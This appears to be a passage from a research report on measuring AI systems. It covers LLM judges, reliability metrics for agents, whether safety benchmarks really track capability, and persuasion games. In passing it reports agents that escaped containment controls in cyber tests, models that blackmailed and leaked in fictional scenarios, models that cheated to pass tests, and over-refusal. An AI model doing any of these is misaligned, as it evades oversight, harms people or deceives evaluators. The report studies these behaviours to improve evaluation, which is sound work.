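Judges can also have position bias, as GPT-4.1-mini did when its options were shuffled. When Norman and colleagues showed Qwen 3 8B the same pairs of answers again, its verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable, scoring 0.992 out of 1. But when they swapped the order of the two answers, it changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs. The preference for longer answers that worried earlier researchers had almost disappeared in all 21 judges, though the study used only one set of instructions. Norman and colleagues also turned off or limited the models'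 step-by-step reasoning, so the models might judge better without those restrictions.

They recommend that anyone deploying a judge should report kappa, swap the order of answers, repeat the test at least three times and use at least two different benchmarks. Swapping the order and repeating the test need no labels, so a team can do both on its own documents.

The software around the judge needs checking too. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) defines reliability partly by whether evaluators can trace how the software read each verdict and what it did with verdicts it couldn't read. For example, a script that counts every unreadable verdict as a pass would raise the scores without any change in the outputs.

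### Judges that cannot answer the question

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge can recognise a correct answer to a question it would get wrong itself. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning from MT-Bench. Six language models answered all 200, and human experts marked the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then marked the responses too, with or without a reference answer.

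The table gives the kappa between the experts and GPT-4o when it marked one response at a time.

| Reference answer given to GPT-4o | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| An expert's answer | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Without an expert's answer, GPT-4o was little better than chance at judging responses to questions it had got wrong. Using its own answer as a reference did not help, because that answer was wrong. The judges were also more likely to pass wrong responses that they had written themselves.

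A model can write the reference answers if experts check them. GPT-4o answers that experts had confirmed as correct worked nearly as well as human-written ones, with an overall kappa of 0.61 against 0.69. This could save a lot of time, because each finance question and its answer took about an hour to write and check. Unchecked references are risky because a wrong one can be worse than none. When Krumdick and colleagues gave the judges a deliberately wrong reference, kappa was 0.21, compared with 0.46 when they gave no reference.

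These kappas may overstate agreement in everyday use, because the researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the experts reached no clear verdict. On the other hand, the judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models can answer more of the questions. An organisation without correct answers still can't tell which questions its judge gets wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) also tested specialist work, using the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears public procurement disputes. It found that a model's grades differed substantially from the human examiners'.

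Reference answers would help with only part of an application, such as whether a supplier holds a required certificate.

### What a few hundred labels buy

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova found most of their models' errors among the consistent answers, and they recommend labelling a small sample before relying on a consistency filter in a new field. If experts check 300 randomly chosen outputs that the filter accepted and find 17 errors, the estimated error rate is 5.7%, plus or minus 2.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. The organisation can then reject a claim that fewer than 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, but it can't tell whether the rate is above or below 5%. Halving the margin to 1.3 points would take about 1,200 labels.

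The sample has to come from the accepted outputs, even though organisations are more likely to already have labels for disputed cases. Each of the 300 outputs should also come from a different case.

Labels can also correct a judge's results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds two rates into its estimates: how often the judge passes good outputs and how often it passes bad ones. In the simplest version of this idea,

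share of good outputs = (judge's pass rate − pass rate for bad outputs) / (pass rate for good outputs − pass rate for bad outputs)

Suppose a judge passes 95% of good outputs, 50% of bad ones and 86% of all outputs. The share of good outputs is then (0.86 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), or 80%. If the judge actually passes 60% of bad outputs, the share is only 74%. A team can estimate the pass rate for bad outputs only from outputs that experts have found to be bad, and a random sample of 100 would contain about 20 of them.

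*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. An organisation that would otherwise need 300 labels would still need at least 150, and the savings in the paper's experiments were less than half. This limit is likely to affect organisations that use an older model to judge a newer one.

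### Setting a threshold for automatic release

An organisation may also want to know which outputs it can release without a human check. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) study systems in which one model writes an answer and a second, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the system releases the answer. Otherwise the first model tries again, and after a fixed number of failed attempts the task goes to a person.

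Raising the threshold reduces the number of answers released, but does not always lower their error rate, because a verifier can give high scores to wrong answers. Cho and Sun therefore use expert evaluations to choose the threshold and the number of attempts:

1. The organisation sets a maximum error rate for released answers, such as 5%, and lists the combinations of threshold and attempts it would consider.
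2. It runs the system on pilot tasks, giving each task one of the thresholds at random. Experts check the first answer that reaches the threshold.
3. For each combination, it calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were exactly 5%. It approves the combination if this probability is low enough, after allowing for the number of combinations tested.
4. It picks the approved combination that releases the most answers. If it approves none, people continue to handle every task.

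In a test on questions about financial reports, the share of tasks that the system completed without a person rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as expert evaluations accumulated, which still left about three-quarters of the tasks to people. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, well below the 5% limit. Simpler rules that released answers after consistently high verifier scores either exceeded the limit or handled at most 1.3% of tasks.

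The closer the true error rate is to the limit, the more evaluations are needed, and halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. For one combination chosen in advance and a 5% limit, 59 evaluations without an error are enough for approval at 95% confidence, as are 93 with one error. To have at least an 80% chance of approval, an organisation would need roughly 120 evaluations if the true error rate were 1%, 630 if it were 3%, and 2,700 if it were 4%.

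Testing several thresholds also requires more evaluations. With five thresholds, Cho and Sun's correction can raise the number of error-free evaluations needed at a single threshold from 59 to 112. An evaluation at one threshold usually can't count towards another, because a different threshold may release a different answer.

Cho and Sun prove that no other method can avoid this rapid growth as the error rate approaches the limit. Their argument uses two systems whose answers and verifier scores look exactly alike, although experts would reject slightly too many answers from one and an acceptable number from the other. An organisation could not tell which system was which, however many times it ran them, until experts checked some of the answers.

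The guarantee holds only while the models, their settings and the mix of tasks stay the same as in the pilot. It also assumes the experts' verdicts are correct and counts every error equally, so a rounding mistake in a report counts as much as an answer that costs a customer their savings. An organisation worried about one kind of severe error would have to set a separate, lower limit for it. Showing that fewer than 1% of released answers contain such an error would require checking 299 answers and finding none with it, by the same calculation as for disagreements between programs.

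## Experiments on capability and its link to safety

A high capability score can be a reason to trust a system or to restrict it, depending on the risk, and Chen and colleagues use both interpretations. An evaluator who includes a capability score in a risk comparison therefore has to decide which interpretation applies.

### Which reading suits which risk

The first reading fits risks that come from mistakes on the assigned task. If a model gives a strong application a score of 2 because it misread a table, a more capable model will probably make that mistake less often.

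The second suits risks that come from misdirection, whether by an attacker, a careless instruction or the system's own choice of method. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that evaluators may judge GPT-5 less safe than the much weaker GPT-2, because only GPT-5 can produce harmful outputs such as weapon designs. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites cybersecurity tests in which AI agents got past the controls meant to contain them, or used their network access to affect real systems. Weaker agents might not have been able to do either.

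The second reading matters more when a system has more access. A model that can only return a score from 1 to 5 can do limited damage, however capable it is, while an agent that can send payments or delete files could do much more. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its authority like an untrusted service account's.

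The safety score that Rabanser and colleagues use for agents combines the two readings:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a low-severity violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. Suppose an older agent commits a low-severity violation on 20% of tasks, while a more capable one commits a high-severity violation on 5%. Both score 0.95. An organisation that could easily undo the first kind of damage but not the second would prefer the older agent, so it should look at the frequency and severity of violations separately.

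### Comparing an AI system with people

Evaluators often measure an AI system's capability against a human baseline. In a fair comparison, the system and the people get the same tasks, information, tools and time. The people should also be similar to those who would otherwise do the work, and the graders shouldn't know who produced which output.

An organisation may have a good reason to relax one of these conditions. If its officers normally spend 20 minutes on an application, giving them a whole day would make the baseline unrealistic. But a 20-minute comparison doesn't show what the officers could do with more time.

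Readers can make that distinction only if evaluators describe the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks evaluators to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Evaluators also have to report any differences between the human test and the AI test, or explain why they have no human baseline. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists a separate 2025 checklist for human baselines in model evaluations.

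A human baseline can help assess either a model's risks or its usefulness. Matching human experts is a warning sign in these chemical and biological tests, but it would be a reason to adopt the model in a test of office work.

### Blind comparisons of professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote them based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the work a professional produced in response, such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

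For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled human and AI work and chose the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took over an hour. Each model produced three outputs per task, and three experts graded each output.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons. These results date from October 2025, so they are weak evidence of how today's models would do.

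The figure counts ties in the model's favour, which makes the model look closer to the experts than it was. If a model wins 36 of 100 comparisons, ties 12 and loses 52, it wins or ties 48. That looks almost like parity, but the experts win or tie 64. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives the model 42.

The result's precision is also limited because there were only 220 tasks, even though each received nine grades. If these were a random sample of such work, the 95% interval could extend up to about 7 points on either side of 47.6%. With only five tasks per occupation, the test can't show whether a model is ready for a particular job.

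In a study by Patwardhan and colleagues, two experts agreed on a comparison 71% of the time. If they had only two choices and used each half the time, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be 0.42. Some disagreement is reasonable because graders could consider style and layout as well as correctness. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but the researchers still recommend human grading.

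The comparison favoured the humans in that the experts had strong professional records, and an organisation's ordinary staff might have done worse. But each request included the full context, which people at work often have to find out for themselves, and this favoured the models. The models did worse in a separate test with less context. The blinding was also imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from filenames, but graders could have recognised some models by their style, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

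The benchmark partly measures how well someone has set up the model. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files originally contained stray black squares. The researchers wrote a general prompt telling the model to check its work and inspect the layout, which eliminated the squares and raised its win rate by 5 points. An organisation that tests with a hasty prompt may reject a model that would have done the job.

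### Turning comparisons into a ranking

With several systems, evaluators can use the Bradley–Terry model to turn pairwise results into a ranking. Chen and colleagues suggest it as one way to combine results. It gives each contestant a positive strength, *s*, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Evaluators compute the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so they can set one strength to 1.

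Suppose human work has a strength of 1 and model A beats it 40% of the time. A's strength is then 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. If model B beats A 60% of the time, B's strength is 1.5 times A's, which is 1. These strengths predict that B will beat human work half the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

That prediction can be wrong because a single number can't represent different kinds of strength. In GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. Graders who care about layout might prefer B to A, while those comparing B with a human might care more about a wrong total. The formula also gives a disastrous loss the same weight as a narrow one. When an organisation compares only one AI system with one existing process, the formula provides no information beyond the win rate.

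### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents that succeed more often also behave more reliably. They compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The agents did 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires them to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. They also handled 26 requests from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some software tools fail. They set the temperature to zero where possible, so most of the variation didn't come from random sampling.

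Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability, which averages scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

The average hides differences between the measures. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But on GAIA, they were not noticeably better at giving higher confidence to tasks they completed than to tasks they failed. A manager could therefore better estimate how many tasks would fail, but still not know which ones to check.

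Recent models also broke fewer rules in the customer-service test, which covered unauthorised changes, identity checks, incorrect charges or refunds, and attempts to talk the agent out of company policy. Mistakes with money remained the most common violation. The overall drop in violations fits the first reading of capability, since an agent that calculates more accurately should issue fewer incorrect refunds. However, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, identified the violations, so the results depend on how well it judged the newer agents.

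Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can find several ways to solve a task. The study's measure of consistency may also contribute to this difference.

### How an agent can be consistent by failing

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36 under the consistency formula, (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate, while an agent that always fails scores 1.

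This makes sense if consistency is supposed to be separate from success. Two agents can each succeed on 60% of runs but have very different consistency scores. If the first succeeds every time on 60% of the tasks and fails every time on the rest, it scores 1. If the second has a 60% chance of success on every task, it scores 0.04. An organisation could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but couldn't do that with the second.

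The formula also means that an agent can become less consistent as it becomes more capable. If its success rate on a difficult task rises from zero to 50%, its consistency score falls from 1 to 0. A small model that fails every hard task may therefore score higher on consistency than a large one that sometimes succeeds. On GAIA, some models were more consistent on harder tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues think repeated failure is the likely reason.

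Using only five runs also makes agents look more consistent than they are. Random variation between sets of five runs raises the expected consistency score from 0.36 to about 0.49 when the true success rate is 80%, and from 0 to 0.20 when it is 50%. Comparisons are still fair when every agent has the same number of runs, but a score from five runs isn't comparable with one from fifty.

Two other scores, for coping with faulty tools and with changed data formats, had little room to improve because most models were already close to the maximum of 1. Together they make up two-ninths of the overall reliability score, which partly explains why that score rose more slowly than accuracy. Rewording was the exception among the robustness measures and still caused large drops in accuracy for several models on GAIA.

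### Which reliability measures need labels

Most of the twelve measures require evaluators to know whether the agent succeeded.

| Measures | Number | What evaluators need |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 1 | The result of each run, success or failure |
| Robustness to tool faults, changed formats and rewording | 3 | Success rates with and without the change |
| Calibration, discrimination and Brier score (the last two test whether successes get higher confidence, and how far confidence is from the result) | 3 | Stated confidence and the result of each task |
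| Consistency of time and cost | 1 | Usage records for successful runs |
| Consistency of the types of action and their order | 2 | Action logs only |
| Compliance with rules and severity of violations | 2 | Action logs, written rules and a judge |

An organisation without labels could therefore calculate only the two action measures exactly as Rabanser and colleagues do. It could also compare costs across all runs instead of only successful ones. A judge can use the logs to check whether an agent followed some rules, such as verifying a customer's identity, but it has to know the right amount to check whether a refund was correct.

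Outcome consistency can be measured without knowing the right answer if a task has only two possible answers, such as approve or reject. The formula gives the same score for a success rate of 80% as for one of 20%, so the evaluator can use the share of runs that approve instead of the success rate. This doesn't work for written reports or code, where two failed runs may have nothing in common.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

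Reliability needs to be measured separately while agents still fail sometimes, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, and only one may be safe to use with suitable restrictions. One objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that always succeeds, since it would be perfectly consistent and could correctly report complete confidence every time. They reply that current agents are far from always succeeding on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep creating harder benchmarks.

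The point about harder benchmarks is weaker than the rest of the reply. An organisation that uses an agent to change flight bookings doesn't need it to succeed on ever harder research problems. If the agent becomes almost perfect at changing bookings, measuring its consistency will add little, but its success rate must be very close to 100% for this to hold. An agent that succeeds on 90% of requests has only a 59% chance of completing five in a row. At 99%, the chance is 95%.

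Even a perfect success rate on τ-bench would not rule out unsafe behaviour, because the benchmark counts a task as successful if the final database is correct. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that changes the right booking for the right customer without verifying who is calling. The final database is correct, but an impostor could later exploit the same shortcut. Evaluators therefore have to check the agent's actions as well.

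### Whether safety benchmarks measure capability

Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that many safety benchmarks ranked models in much the same order as a general capability score did, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes *Safetywashing* as an audit of the difference between claims about AI safety and the evidence behind them.

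In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure and used rank correlations to check whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly. They dropped eight benchmarks that had formatting problems or barely distinguished between models.

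Benchmarks of the same capability generally agreed, but benchmarks of the same safety concept often didn't, and some correlations within refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content were close to zero or negative. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own group. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative.

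The accuracy score from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, shows how this can happen. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet Desai and colleagues note that it is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

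Benchmarks scored by a language model also tended to resemble each other, whatever they were meant to measure. When Desai and colleagues separated these benchmarks from the rest, the scoring method predicted similarity, but the safety or capability concept being measured did not. An evaluator who sees two safety benchmarks agree should therefore check whether they use the same kind of judge.

The results for refusal were clearer. In tests, models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A vendor that publishes results for only one kind of request can therefore make an overcautious or overly permissive model look good.

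A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate with capability. If harm comes from calculation errors, a good safety test should give higher scores to models that calculate well. But an organisation may learn little from that test that it couldn't learn from a capability score. Desai and colleagues also warn that safety benchmarks may agree weakly because the concept they measure has several distinct parts.

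### Agents that are safe because they fail

Results on four benchmarks for AI agents were more mixed. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with two sets of knowledge and science questions, then compared it with success at customer-service tasks and with two kinds of safety.

Capability had a rank correlation of +0.60 with task success. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44, so more capable models tended to behave worse in those scenarios. Its correlation with resisting "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, was close to zero, at +0.08.

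The negative result only weakly supports the second reading of capability. When Wang and colleagues expanded the group to 40 models, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks shrank to −0.16. The correlation with resisting jailbreaks rose to +0.34 across 41 models. Neither change was large enough to rule out chance. Models from different developers also differed in safety despite similar capability scores, so an organisation can't infer a model's safety from its capability score.

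These results are consistent with the fall in rule violations that Rabanser and colleagues found. Charging the correct amount is part of doing a customer-service job well, so a more capable agent should make fewer billing mistakes. Whether a model refuses to blackmail someone depends on its tendencies, and extra skill could make it better at blackmail.

Wang and colleagues also found problems with the benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks, and scores it as safer the less of them it completes. An agent that tries to cause harm and fails therefore counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with some of the lowest science scores, ranked first out of 18 on this benchmark. Weakness alone can't explain the ranking, because the similarly weak Mistral-Nemo came fifteenth. But the score doesn't distinguish refusal from incompetence, and an incompetent agent may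 become unsafe when it is upgraded.

Another benchmark, R-Judge, tests how well models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and gets an F1 of 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, even though all five can tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. An organisation that used such a program as a safety monitor would receive a warning about every action.

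Small samples can also produce spurious correlations. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found that those scoring well on AgentHarm did worse at recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Wang and colleagues, who are independent researchers, planned each stage after seeing earlier results and describe the work as exploratory.

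Some people who build safety benchmarks share these doubts. In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), some developers questioned how meaningful the benchmarks were, and many didn't know whether or how others used theirs.

### When the capability score is wrong

Capability scores depend on answer keys and tests that may contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy significantly and improved calibration. An agent that was rightly confident had looked overconfident whenever the answer key counted its correct work as wrong.

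OpenAI found similar flaws in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that developers have widely used to compare coding models. In February 2026, it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

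Faulty tests can make a model look worse than it is, while problems it has seen before can make it look better. The two faults can also combine, because a model that remembers the expected solution may pass a faulty test that a correct but different program would fail. Among the top-scoring models, a higher score could then reflect better memory instead of better programming.

Cheating creates a larger uncertainty. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating.

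How to score cheating depends on the risk being assessed. If a model makes the tests pass without writing working software, an organisation that needed the software should count the run as a failure. If the organisation is worried about what the model could do against the organisation's controls, the same run is evidence of ability, and counting it only as a failure would understate the danger.

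## Experiments on interaction between systems and with people

In most of the tests so far, a system works alone on a fixed task. Once in use, it also interacts with applicants who want a high score and staff who may accept its answers without checking them. Researchers study these situations with automatically scored games between systems and with randomised trials in which people do the work.

### One round of a persuasion duel

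Chen and colleagues give no scoring formulas for the three kinds of game they propose. They assume that the rules treat both sides alike and that winning is relevant to the risk being assessed.

In a persuasion duel, a system gains points by shifting its opponent's stated belief and loses points for changing its own belief without good reason. Suppose system A estimates an 80% probability that an application shows relevant experience, and system B estimates 30%. After three exchanges, A has moved to 70% and B to 55%.

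A judge model then reads the transcript. It finds that A changed its position because B pointed out that a subcontractor had carried out one of the projects. B changed its position after A merely repeated its claim more forcefully, so B receives a penalty.

| System | Shift caused in the opponent | Penalty for its own unjustified shift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| B | 10 | 25 | −15 |

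A wins whether or not the application really shows relevant experience. If it doesn't, A has won by using a bad argument to move B away from the right answer. The penalty is meant to discourage B from accepting such arguments, but it works only if the judge can recognise them. A judge that could do this reliably could probably have settled the disagreement itself.

*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which one model tries to convince another of a claim the researchers know is false. The persuader's score is the share of attempts that succeed, and the listener's resistance is 1 minus that share, so a 60% success rate means 40% resistance. Because both scores come from the same success rate, testing one pair of models can't show whether the persuader is skilled or the listener is gullible.

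Testing a system with several partners can help separate its ability to persuade from its susceptibility to persuasion. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) paired eight models, using each as both persuader and target, and found that susceptibility varied far more than the ability to persuade. These were older models, but the result suggests that a system's record in head-to-head tests may depend heavily on its opponents.

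In experiments on six models, *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that the models were easier to persuade when researchers asked them to state their confidence. A duel scored on stated probabilities might therefore make both systems seem easier to persuade than they would be in actual work.

### Prediction and compression games

In a prediction–surprise game, a system earns points for predicting its opponent's next move and for producing new counterarguments. For example, system A might privately predict that system B will mention a missing certificate. A program compares the prediction with B's reply, then measures how much A's next argument differs from the earlier ones. Neither score requires labels, but an irrelevant argument may score as high for novelty as a good one.

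In a compression–reconstruction game, one system shortens a message and another tries to recover the original. For example, the first system might summarise a supplier's application in 30 words, and the second would then state the supplier's budget, dates and certificates from the summary. The score could be the share of these facts that the second system gets right. Evaluators can check the answers against the original application, so nobody has to decide whether the supplier deserves the contract.

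The word game Taboo is a close published equivalent. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) describes how clembench, a collection of games for language models, runs it. In one round, Llama 3.1 405B played both the describer and the guesser. The describer had to convey the word "ugly" without using it or the words "displeasing", "despicable" and "unattractive". Its clue described something that isn't pleasing to look at and often makes a bad impression. The guesser answered "eyesore", so the program that runs the game prompted the describer for another clue.

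When one model does both the describing and the reconstructing, a good result may partly reflect habits the two copies share. The describer might choose clues that its copy understands but a person would not. An organisation that wants clear summaries for its staff should have people do the reconstructing.

A model can also lose by breaking the format rules. *clembench-2024* (2024) counts such games as not played and reports their frequency separately from the quality of completed games. In later clembench results, people averaged 86.9 out of 100 for quality on a set of these games, compared with 82.2 for o3-mini, the leading model at the time. Separate scores help an organisation decide what to fix, because software can often correct a badly formatted answer but not an unclear clue.

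### What large tournaments have found

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran tournaments in chess, poker and Werewolf. In Werewolf, eight players talk and vote to eliminate one another. Two of them are secretly werewolves, and the rest try to identify them. To reduce the role of luck, the researchers had each pair of poker models play 20,000 hands, swapping seats and replaying every deal.

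The rankings varied widely between games:

| Model | Chess (11 models) | Poker (10 models) | Werewolf (8 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1st | 8th | 1st |
| GPT-5.2 | 4th | 1st | 3rd |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8th | 4th | 4th |
| Grok 4 | 5th | 3rd | 7th |

An evaluator who had used only chess would have chosen Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which lost money at poker. It folded too often, which is costly in two-player poker but has no counterpart in chess.

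Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) later extended the platform to 39 models and ten games in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, and used the Bradley–Terry model to combine the results into a single rating for each model. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal ratings in the first release (247 and 243). However, Opus 5 was stronger on games that experts said required planning and spatial reasoning, while Sol was stronger on those involving beliefs, social reasoning and language. In poker, Sol beat Opus 5 by 118 matches to 82.

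The full set of 147,015 games cost about $1.4 million at the prices developers pay to use the models, and poker accounted for nearly three-quarters of that. Chen and colleagues present games as a cheap evaluation method. That claim is more plausible for short exchanges between two systems, but even for these, an evaluator would need about 780 games to have an 80% chance of detecting that one system wins 55% of the time.

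Plomecka and colleagues scheduled fewer games between pairs whose order was already clear, which cut the total by 62% compared with giving every pair the full number. When they replayed the method on an earlier chess tournament, it found the same top five models with 1,462 games instead of 6,120. The reduction would be smaller for an organisation comparing two similar systems, because close contests need the most games.

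Winning a contest between models can depend on several abilities. In *The Token Games* (2026), models set puzzles for each other and solve them, and a model that solves hard puzzles may not be good at inventing them. In *CodeClash* (2025), models submit programs that compete over 15 rounds, and the model that wins more rounds wins the tournament. A model whose program fails badly in seven rounds could still win the tournament by narrowly winning the other eight.

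### When results go in a circle

In a game, system A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors. An evaluator who tested only two systems would not see this and might conclude that the winner was generally stronger.

Results against a common opponent can mislead in a similar way. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model rated 1890 in games against the chess program Stockfish, compared with 2001 and 2021 for two rival models. Under the usual rating formula, CHSM8's model should have scored about 35% and 32% against them, but it won both matches, with 57.5% and 56.1%. The rivals were better at exploiting the deliberate mistakes of a weakened Stockfish, a skill that helped less when the models played each other.

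In the poker tournament, GPT-5 mini lost far more money than any other model, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash Preview. An organisation that expects a particular type of opponent should test against that type, because a model's overall standing may not predict its results against that opponent.

Some circles are due to chance. If three systems are equally good and each pair plays one decisive game, a circle appears a quarter of the time. Repeating the games would show that no system has a real advantage.

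An automated judge can also produce circular results, preferring system A's answers to B's and B's to C's, but C's to A's. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines such cases and proposes comparing each system with several others in a tournament. This gives a more stable ranking, but the ranking will still reflect the judge's preferences.

### Why the winner may be the riskier system

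Persuading others and resisting persuasion have different effects on safety. Suppose one system gains 30 points for persuading its opponents and loses 10 for giving in to bad arguments, while another gains only 5 and never gives in. The first has the higher total, 20 points to 5, but the second would be the safer choice for scoring applications, because that system doesn't need to persuade anyone and applicants will try to persuade it.

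The winner could also influence the human reader if it explains its scores. A persuasive but wrong explanation could lead the reader to change a correct score, removing the disagreement that would have brought in a third reviewer. An evaluator should therefore report a system's ability to persuade separately from its resistance to persuasion.

Resistance to persuasion isn't always good, because a system should change its answer when someone points out a real mistake. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tests models with appeals that support the right answer and appeals that support a wrong one. After three turns of misleading persuasion on a set of exam questions, GPT-4o kept its correct answer only 27% of the time, the best result among nine models. These models are now old, but the design is still useful because a model that never changed its answer would do well against misleading appeals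 but fail to accept any corrections.

Changing an agent's stated belief may not affect what it does next. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tried to persuade models before they began coding or web research, and found no reliable link between how easily they were persuaded and how they later behaved. It used only five tasks of each kind and a single persuasive statement, so it could easily have missed an effect.

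Winning a game is therefore at best indirect evidence of safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* acknowledges that proxies such as simulated games weaken the deductive basis of a safety argument, which must then rely more on statistical inference.

### Nine tests of persuasion with different winners

If different persuasion tests measure the same ability, they should rank models similarly. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on the same 15 models. In one test, the model had to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. In others, it had to trick another model into donating money or saying a secret word.

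The average rank correlation between the eight reliable tests was only 0.25. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Random variation is unlikely to explain why the rankings differed so much, because the researchers checked how reproducible each test was.

Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as a failed attempt, so a capable model that declined to act as a con artist ranked low. Models that refused some tasks but not others reduced the agreement between tests by about a quarter. Models' scores on most tests of honest persuasion tracked their general capability, but their scores on two of the three reliable manipulation tests did not.

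If refusals count as failures, a low score can mean that a model can't manipulate people or that it refuses to. Counting them this way is reasonable if the organisation wants to know how the system behaves as supplied. If someone might remove the safeguards, the organisation also needs to know how well the model performs when it complies.

Dementaviciute and colleagues excluded tournaments from their comparison because a model's result depends on which other models take part. The same objection applies to persuasion duels, where almost any system will look dominant if the supplier chooses an easily persuaded opponent.

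Tests between models may also be weak evidence of how well models persuade people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, 2026) found that ordinary language models told to act as people did not reproduce how people's beliefs changed during a conversation. In *Among Them* (2025), a social-deduction game for eight models, larger models had no persuasive advantage and models that wrote more won fewer games. However, experiments with people have found that writing more can help considerably.

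### AI against expert human persuaders

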